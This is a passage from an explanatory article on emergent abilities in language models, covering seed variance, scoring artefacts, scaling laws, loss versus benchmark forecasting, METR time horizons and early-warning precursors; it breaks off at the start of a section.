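| All test scores are this noisy | Ten ordinary datasets | Scores stayed stable |
| Scoring answers as right or wrong exaggerates small changes | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one | The swings remained |
| Behaviour changes at random from one training step to the next | Train for one more step, even at a high learning rate | Probabilities barely changed |
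| The weights are oscillating around a stable solution | Average five consecutive checkpoints | The swings shrank but did not disappear |

We would expect the first result if two strategies coexist. When both are right 95% of the time, accuracy is 95% whatever their shares, so large shifts between them would not show up on ordinary questions or in the aggregate loss. The other results are less decisive. Small changes could add up over the many training steps between checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart. A modest change in the relative scores of two answers can also produce a large change in their probabilities. If the right answer's score goes from 3 below its rival's to 3 above, its probability rises from 5% to 95%.

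The whole model does not switch strategies at once, either. Across checkpoints, results on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and results on judging sentiment and identifying topics had a correlation near zero. Results on the original and paraphrased reviews were strongly correlated, which suggests that the swings reflect real differences between checkpoints. Larger models had higher correlations between datasets.

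Wen and colleagues suspect that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for limited capacity, and that recent training data may affect which prevails. When they continued training OLMo 3 on data selected to favour calculation or pattern-matching, the model settled on the intended behaviour, which shows that data can influence the outcome. But the experiment does not show that differences between neighbouring stretches of 20 billion tokens caused the original swings. Those differences should be very small, because the original data was randomly shuffled.

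In the first version of the paper, posted in May 2026, Wen and colleagues attributed the switches to "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". In the September version, they refer only to different computations. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because they measured behaviour and did not trace or transplant the mechanisms behind it.

### How far the comparison with children goes

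Overlapping waves theory describes several of these models well. Old strategies remain after new ones appear, and the share of each can change gradually. New strategies also reuse parts of old ones. A child who counts up from the larger number still relies on counting, and constrained recall similarly kept the second layer that copying had used. The reversals in OLMo 3 are also compatible with the theory, which allows a child to return to a worse strategy after learning a good one.

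The comparison is weaker on how a new strategy becomes established. The small transformers have nothing like the novelty points in Siegler's simulation. In Gibson and colleagues' account, the leading strategy receives most of the learning signal, so a strategy that starts late may never develop.

Children usually choose one strategy for each problem, while a transformer can blend several in a single prediction. Suppose the old strategy gives answer A a probability of 0.9, the new one gives it 0.1, and each has a 50% share. A learner that chooses would give A a probability of 0.9 on half the trials and 0.1 on the rest, while one that blends would give it 0.5 every time. Both would answer A half the time, so researchers could not distinguish them by their answers alone, but they can read a model's probabilities directly. Park and colleagues matched predictions across many sequences with a single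 set of weights, which suggests blending. The arithmetic neurons are closer to children's adaptive choice, since each responds only to certain numbers, but many of them still act on the same problem.

A child may change strategy between trials, but a model with fixed weights produces essentially the same probabilities each time it is given the same prompt. Randomly sampling from those probabilities makes its answers vary, but that does not mean its strategy has changed. To detect such a change, researchers have to compare different prompts or checkpoints.

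Siegler could separate children's strategies that an average would hide by sorting the trials, but sorting does not work if a model mixes strategies within each prediction. Researchers then need prompts for which the strategies give different answers, such as those with swapped labels, or experiments that remove or transplant the parts of the model each strategy uses.

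## Are sudden jumps between model sizes real?

The best-known jumps in AI capability come from comparing finished models rather than following one model through training. Researchers plot the scores of separately trained models against their size, usually with only one model at each size. A jump between neighbouring points may come from the extra size, the way the researchers scored the answers, or luck in one of the two training runs.

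### The claim of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, collects dozens of examples in which models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and much better beyond it. It reports size in both parameters and training compute, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). The table gives some of its examples, all from 2022 or earlier.

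| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

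Flat scores among smaller models were a poor guide to how larger models would perform. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, a larger model, later succeeded without any major change to the architecture.

The size at which an ability appears in the table depends on the model. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where neither GPT-3 with 175 billion nor LaMDA with 137 billion had done so. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in architecture may explain this. They had only one run per model, so they could not rule out luck, but luck would have had to affect many tasks at once.

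### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that a strict score can make smooth improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
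|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points to the strict score, and the smaller step from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. But the number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the gain in accuracy, with no jump.

A small test makes the effect worse. A model that already gets half of the tokens right, but answers only one question in 1,000 correctly, looks incapable on a 100-question test because it scores zero about nine times in ten.

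Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump with model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also tested the models on many more problems and found that even the smallest did better than chance when only exact answers counted.

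Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and whether the model gave the right option the highest probability. That figure depends partly on how many BIG-Bench results use those two scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't have the outputs of most of the models, so they couldn't check whether those models' jumps would disappear under another score. They did have LaMDA's outputs, and its jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

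They also created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed pictures, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When a picture counted as a success only if its error was below a cut-off, an "ability" appeared suddenly. This shows that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced every reported one. The paper denies only some of the claimed abilities and says that language models may have others. Schaeffer went further in comments to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and blamed the choice of metric alone.

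### When only a perfect answer is useful

The strict score may still be the one that matters to someone using a model, because a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account even if the rest are right.

Long tasks have the same property. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of

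n = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. That is 69 steps at p = 0.99, 138 at 0.995 and 693 at 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy on single steps can be worth far more than they seem. The formula is only a first approximation, since accuracy can change over a long task and models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

Both formulas also assume that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues accept is false. Suppose a model gets 95% of tokens right because it answers 95% of questions perfectly and gets every token wrong in the rest. Its strict score is then 95%, not the 60% expected if errors were independent. Token accuracy shows whether a model is improving, but we can't use it to calculate the success rate on whole answers without knowing how the errors cluster.

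### Measuring progress below the first success

Some tests give no partial credit that researchers could use instead. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues described how to get around this by giving models part of the solution. They used Delphi, a family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

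Without help, the models scored close to zero until 10²² FLOPs. When the researchers showed them the worked solution with half its words hidden, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. Larger models generally did better at each level of help. The models were therefore already improving at something relevant with about a thousandth of the compute at which scores without help began to rise.

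Hints also made the later rise easier to predict. Van Adrichem and colleagues used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. They used the hinted scores of models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs to forecast the largest model's unaided score. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, while a forecast from unaided scores was 13 points too low. But filling gaps in a solution is easier than finding one, so a small model's score with hints does not mean that it could solve the problems alone.

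### Changes that remain under a smoother score

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument about scoring. They reported that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer was already improving in small models even though their accuracy wasn't. They said the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a sequence of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that scoring only the top option also creates a threshold, since a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option first.

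*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests that answer on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If the underlying improvement were gradual, this score should start falling well before accuracy rises. But accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve at about the same point, which is evidence against a pure scoring effect on these two tests. However, the study plots scores against the models' loss rather than their size, and it shows a bend in the curve, which is a weaker finding than a jump.

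### Hundreds of models at each size

None of these studies could say how much a result depended on luck. To find out, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the seed. The revised paper appeared at the 2026 ICML conference as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Its first experiments used two tasks that required models to handle longer examples than they had trained on:

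- **Counting:** given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, the model writes "5, 6, 7, 8, 9". It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and took a test with 60. There were 250 seeds at each size.
- **Addition:** the model adds two numbers, writing the last digit of the answer first, with labels to show which digits line up. It trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and took a test with 40. There were 200 seeds at each size.

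The researchers enlarged the models by adding either layers or attention heads. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. Models of the same size were trained with the same data and settings, so only chance separated the high scores from the low ones.

Plots with one model per size looked very different depending on the seed. On the counting task, some seeds gave a sharp jump and others an almost straight line. Zhao and colleagues sorted the plots by a measure called breakthroughness, which divides the total rise in score by the typical step between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared step). Scores of 0, 1, 2, 90 and 91 have a breakthroughness of 91, while scores of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 have one of 4. Models of different sizes have unrelated starting weights even when they use the same seed number, so each plot is in effect a series of separate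 draws.

### How a smooth probability looks like a jump

To see how the draws produce a jump, suppose a run scores 90% if it learns the task and 0% if it does not, and the chance of learning it rises steadily over six model sizes.

| Size | Chance of learning the task | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
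| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 6 | 95% | 85.5% | 90% |

The average rises gradually, but the most common score jumps between sizes 3 and 4. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 55% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, and it could come between any two neighbouring sizes. In most other cases the scores rise, fall back and rise again.

In the addition results, the most common accuracy across runs jumped at a certain model size. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs rose more gradually, except from two layers to three, where both changed sharply.

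The counting results were stranger, because average accuracy fell over a range of sizes before rising again as the researchers added attention heads to four-layer models. Fewer runs scored above 50% in that range, but those that did kept getting better as the models grew. The larger models were only less likely to acquire the ability, but someone with one model per size could have concluded that they were losing it.

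### The smallest model that can learn a task

The sharp change at three layers supports a version of the original claim. Models that were highly successful at addition appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity needed for the task. Most runs at that size still failed, and success became the most common result only in larger models.

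This gap arises because minimum capacity is the size at which the chance of success rises above zero, but a plot with one model per size will usually show a jump only when that chance is near a half. In the invented example, models of size 1 already have the capacity, but the most common score doesn't change until size 4. It would take 59 runs at size 1 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

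Some tasks plausibly require a minimum number of layers. One-layer models of every width failed to count to the test length, although all of them were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Induction heads are another example, because they need two layers in an ordinary transformer.

The evidence for a sudden threshold has two weaknesses, though. Even if all 200 runs at some size fail, the true chance of success could be as high as 1.5%, so it is hard to tell whether success is impossible or just unlikely. Layers also come only in whole numbers, so going from two to three is a 50% increase, with no size in between where a gradual change could show.

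### Do the two clusters come from scoring?

Exact match marks a 40-digit sum wrong if even one digit is wrong, so the metric itself could have split the scores into two clusters. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the lowest probability that a model gave to any correct token in each answer and averaged it over the test. The two clusters remained for addition but were less distinct for counting, where the failing runs were more spread out.

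This measure is continuous but still severe, because a single weak token sets the value for the whole answer. A sceptic could ask for the average over all tokens, which Schaeffer and colleagues used in their tests. Zhao and colleagues object that errors are so rare that an average would hide them. Two further experiments use the ordinary loss, which avoids this disagreement.

In the first experiment, they trained small language models on artificial English sentences and tested whether they could turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, while a model that always moves the first auxiliary would begin with "Doesn't". The questions seen in training fitted both rules. Of the 80 six-layer models, each trained from a different seed, most followed the correct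 rule every time and some never did. The three-layer models formed one cluster, following it around 70% of the time, so the larger models were more divided in this experiment. The clusters were also visible in the loss, and Hartigan's dip test rejected a single peak.

The same task is a counterexample to the idea that the probability of success changes smoothly beneath apparent jumps. When the share of sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%, average accuracy over the 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to 80%. The probability of success must have jumped too, at least between the mixtures tested.

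The second experiment used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter version with random weights, then continued training it on mixtures of news and MMLU-style questions, with 80 random restarts per mixture. Accuracy on MMLU again fell into clusters. Loss on MMLU also separated the weaker models into groups that accuracy had hidden, the opposite of what a scoring effect would produce. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, with 20 restarts per mixture, gave similar results.

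The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 restarts had a single smooth peak. Models that predicted text almost equally well could therefore be in different clusters on MMLU, and overall loss would be a poor predictor of a model's cluster.

### How far the results apply to the largest models

Each side of the dispute explains part of the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that strict scores and small tests exaggerate jumps, and this is enough to explain the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic. It cannot explain why models that differ only in their random seed form separate groups even when measured by loss. Wei and colleagues were right that a model can be too small to learn a task at all, but the sizes in their table are poor estimates of that limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises checking whether a claimed jump persists with a different metric, selection of questions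 and prompt. Zhao and colleagues' results show that it should also be checked with different seeds.

Those results may not carry over to large models. The counting and addition models were tiny and had a single task. The Qwen models shared all their earlier layers, so the experiment measures luck in relearning the last part of the network. Much of that relearning may be learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which Zhao and colleagues regard as the source of sudden gains on MMLU. They also varied the share of MMLU questions, which changes the data rather than the model size.

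The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied fill part of the gap. All of them were trained from scratch on ordinary text, and the share of successful seeds still rose with size. But the largest model in the study had 410 million parameters, and each task was a single prompt. Delphi extends to 25 billion parameters, with three seeds at every level of compute except the highest. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the results of the three seeds, but three runs would be too few to reveal two clusters even if reported separately.

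Luck should matter less for a simple skill in a very large model, since the larger Pythia models learned to repeat a sequence with all ten seeds. It should also matter less for a broad benchmark, which averages over many skills, so good and bad luck partly cancel. Luck would matter most for a narrow, difficult skill that a model is only just large enough to learn, which is also where people look for the next sudden gain. Developers seldom train their largest model more than once, so nobody has measured how much luck matters there. If one such model fails a test, another of the same size might pass it.

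## What can loss and benchmark curves predict?

Forecasters have to predict what a new model will be able to do from the results of other models, usually smaller or older ones. They plot those results and extend the curve. To forecast a particular ability, they first predict loss from computing power, then predict the ability from loss. The second prediction is much less reliable than the first.

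### From compute to loss to an ability

The first step relies on a scaling law. Across a wide range of training runs, aggregate loss roughly follows

L = E + aC^(−b),

where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from small runs. As an invented example, let E be 1 and b be 0.05, and let a run with 10²² FLOPs have a loss of 2. A run with 100 times the compute should then have a loss of 1.794. If b is really 0.055, the loss will be 1.776. A 10% error in the exponent moves the forecast by only 1%.

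Now suppose the success rate on some task is 1/(1 + e^(100(L − L₀))), where L₀ is the loss at which a model succeeds half the time. If L₀ is 1.794, the forecaster expects the new model to succeed 50% of the time, but it will actually succeed 86% of the time. The forecaster may not know L₀ either. Any model whose loss is more than 0.05 above L₀ scores under 1%, so the forecaster can learn from near-zero scores only that L₀ is lower than the losses of the models tested.

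*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports that models of different sizes began to beat chance on MMLU at about the same loss, roughly 2.2 nats. That makes loss a better guide than size to when a model will beat chance. But the researchers found this threshold after their models had crossed it, and the 2.2 figure applies only to the text and tokenizer they used.

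In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on the second step and found smooth, predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores fell, fluctuated, jumped or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could alter the trend completely.

One reason is that an average over all tokens hides changes that affect only a few of them. Another is luck, since the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues retrained had similar overall losses but very different MMLU scores. Loss also depends on confidence, not just accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 80% of yes-or-no questions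 and 0.1 on the rest has an average loss of 0.54. A model that gives it 0.99 on 85% of them and 0.01 on the rest is right more often, but its average loss is 0.70 because its wrong predictions are made with higher confidence.

### OpenAI's case for loss as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. On this view, progress in prediction is the main thing to track.

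Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is the same as aggregate loss because perplexity is e raised to the loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, not how well it completes tasks.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of 37%, 40% and 47% (the geometric mean). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50%.

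These figures show how little we can tell from the loss about what a model can do. Nobody could have predicted from a change in loss of 0.15 nats per token that a model would go from GPT-4's mathematics to solving famous open problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a similar comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

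### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he also has doubts, because pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things.

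The clearest evidence is a set of OpenAI models that Anthropic scored on its own index of general capability. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's article, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, the score rose from 130 to 140, also at nearly constant loss.

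A weaker version of Pachocki's argument could still be right. If reinforcement learning can only build on what a model learned in pretraining, a lower pretraining loss would raise the level the model can eventually reach. GPT-4.5 did beat GPT-4o by 10 points. But a forecaster also needs to know how much reinforcement learning the developer will add, which matters more than loss in this table.

The two companies also disagree about what a limit on loss would do. Pachocki suggests that each developer could commit not to go below a certain loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan objects that such a limit misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica reports another objection from Anthropic, that developers could use the wait to find better training methods.

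Comparing losses between companies is difficult too, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 250 nats. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 225, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.11. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes a way to correct for this.

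### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

OpenAI's curve also has a sharp bend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data two days after OpenAI published them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times. The range is wide because two lines with a movable join have four adjustable numbers, and OpenAI published figures for only 13 models.

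Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should slow rather than accelerate, since each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. One possible explanation for the acceleration is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, which says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This account fits the flat stretch before the acceleration, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

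These explanations lead to different forecasts. Starting from 0.76, loss would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and in nearly three years at the old one. If OpenAI was catching up, the average rate since GPT-4 may be a better guide. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91, so reaching 0.76 in the second half of 2026 means a fall of roughly 0.04 a year. At that rate, loss would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half.

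The bend could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer divides code into fewer tokens, it raises the loss per token and could hide a real improvement in the flat stretch. The test set is small, as OpenAI admits, and consists entirely of code. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data. A larger share could lower this loss without improving the model's predictions of other text as much.

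Techkoll reports no matching break in early 2026 in two other measures of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and METR's own index. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their progress came from this skill. The skill raises benchmark scores but does not lower pretraining loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

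### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known curve shows how long a task AI models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the method. Models attempt a large set of tasks that people have also done, and the time those people took serves as the measure of difficulty. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which one can write as

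P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the model succeeds half the time. When METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example that opens AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, it does not mean that the model can be trusted with any task of that length. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of under 7 hours.

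In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Such an error shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

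An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error.

Averaging makes the trend regular even if models learn individual tasks at irregular times. Imagine that the set contains 20 tasks for every doubling of length. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models should master about 5.6 tasks a month. Let the date at which they first solve each task scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 6 months. If the scatter is independent from task to task, the error in the date at which the horizon reaches a given length is about

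√(0.56 × 6/5.6) = 0.8 months.

The average is then more than seven times as predictable as any single task in it. This assumes that the tasks are learned independently. A new training method that made a hundred tasks solvable at once would bend the curve.

A regular average can also leave out work that the tasks do not cover well. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in most of METR's tasks, so the main trend may overstate progress on other work.

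### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 79% in eight months

Single benchmarks can move much faster than these averages. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reports both scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

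No curve fitted to the March scores could have predicted this rise, because they were all close to zero. But the rise may have been gradual. If the best score started at 1% and the logarithm of its odds then rose steadily, the scores at two-month intervals would be 1%, 4%, 16%, 46% and 79%. A forecaster who started measuring in May could then have predicted the rise. However, this path is only an interpolation between two points, and a single jump in September would fit them equally well.

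Neither path would show whether a jump occurred within a training run. The models behind the March and November scores came from separate runs, and their developers may have changed the architecture, the data and the amount of reinforcement learning in between. Once the test was public, developers could also train on similar environments. Many gradual improvements, each present from early in its own run, could produce the same rise across releases.

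Scores also depend on the test setup. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one. A gap of that size between two releases could be mistaken for a leap in ability. To detect a jump within training, a developer would have to test many checkpoints from one run with the same setup and look at the results for each environment separately.

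### Four kinds of forecast

Curves are most useful for forecasting average performance on a broad and fairly stable set of tasks. If the longest public horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and continues to double every 3.6 months, it will be about 270 hours a year later. It would be about 350 hours if the doubling time were 10% shorter, and 220 hours if it were 10% longer. This range is narrow enough for planning, provided that the trend holds and METR can still recruit people for test tasks that take seven working weeks.

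It is harder to predict when models will gain a specific ability. At the same rate, the horizon will reach 100 hours in about seven months. But if the dates for individual tasks vary by 6 months around the trend, as in the invented example, there is only about a two-thirds chance that models will first solve a particular 100-hour task between one and thirteen months from now. If the horizon estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the seven-month estimate shifts by another four months in either direction. Where models still score close to zero, forecasters need a finer measure, such as the hinted scores that van Adrichem and colleagues used.

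Curves can predict almost nothing specific about an ability that nobody has named. A benchmark score can be plotted only after someone has thought of the ability and written a test for it. Loss doesn't require such a test, since any skill that helps a model predict text can lower it, but the total does not identify the skill. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast that likewise doesn't identify a skill. Past experience makes it reasonable to expect something new there, but the forecast would not help anyone prepare for a particular danger, and it would be hard to prove wrong.

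A break in the trend is visible in a curve only after it has happened. If horizons began doubling twice as fast, they would gain one doubling on the old trend every 3.6 months. Individual models typically scatter by half a doubling, so it would take about 3.6 months for one model to stand out clearly.

Even then, the cause may remain in dispute. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the ECI, found that the best ECI score had grown 90% faster since April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. But in a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no speed-up in one of four measures, which came from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

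A second break came in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI now does some of the research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 break to OpenAI's models alone and suggests that Anthropic's may be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new speed, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could make progress accelerate again.

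The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the pace of AI progress to 2030 hard to predict. It considers three outcomes plausible: a slowdown or plateau, perhaps from shortages of data or energy; continued progress at current rates; and a dramatic acceleration, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. It does not try to predict breaks like the bend in OpenAI's loss, which Cotra and Denain place in February 2026, the same month the report came out. The public learned of that bend nine months later, when OpenAI released its figures.

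## Can measurements beyond the training curve give earlier warning?

Parts of a mechanism can form before the ability they support, so measuring them could give warning before a training curve bends. For example, an ordinary induction head can't work without a previous-token head. An internal measurement that changes before an ability appears is called a precursor. Researchers have found many precursors by looking back over finished runs. Howe (2026) argues in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that nobody had scored how well precursors work as forecasts, and scores them for induction in small models.

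### What a scored forecast needs

A forecaster first has to define the event. Howe tried dating it to when a run reached half of its own highest score, but one unusually high score late in training could change that date. A fixed threshold that the model must pass on two measurements in a row is more reliable.

Baherwani and colleagues dated abilities in Pythia models by testing a checkpoint near the middle of training, then one in the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if a model never loses an ability once gained, which they checked for their tasks. The OLMo 3 model that Wen and colleagues tested lost an ability and regained it within 40 billion tokens, so there is no single point in training when it acquired that ability.

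Lead time is the time between the alarm and the event, and an alarm after the event doesn't count as a warning. Among runs where the ability never appears, the false-alarm rate is the share in which the alarm goes off. Even a low rate can make many of the alarms false if most of the abilities being watched for never appear. Suppose a developer watches for 100 abilities, five of which are coming. A system that warns of all five, and of 5% of the other 95, will raise about ten alarms, and about half of them will be false.

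Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the ability never appears. A run that stopped too early is a poor test, because the ability might have appeared with more training. Howe therefore made blocked runs, either by removing the training data that the ability depends on or by using an architecture that cannot support it.

A forecast should also come with an interval that contains the event as often as stated. Howe measured the errors in one set of runs and used them to set the interval widths for another. For a fair test, the forecaster must fix the rule before the test runs exist.

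### Thirty runs with a known precursor

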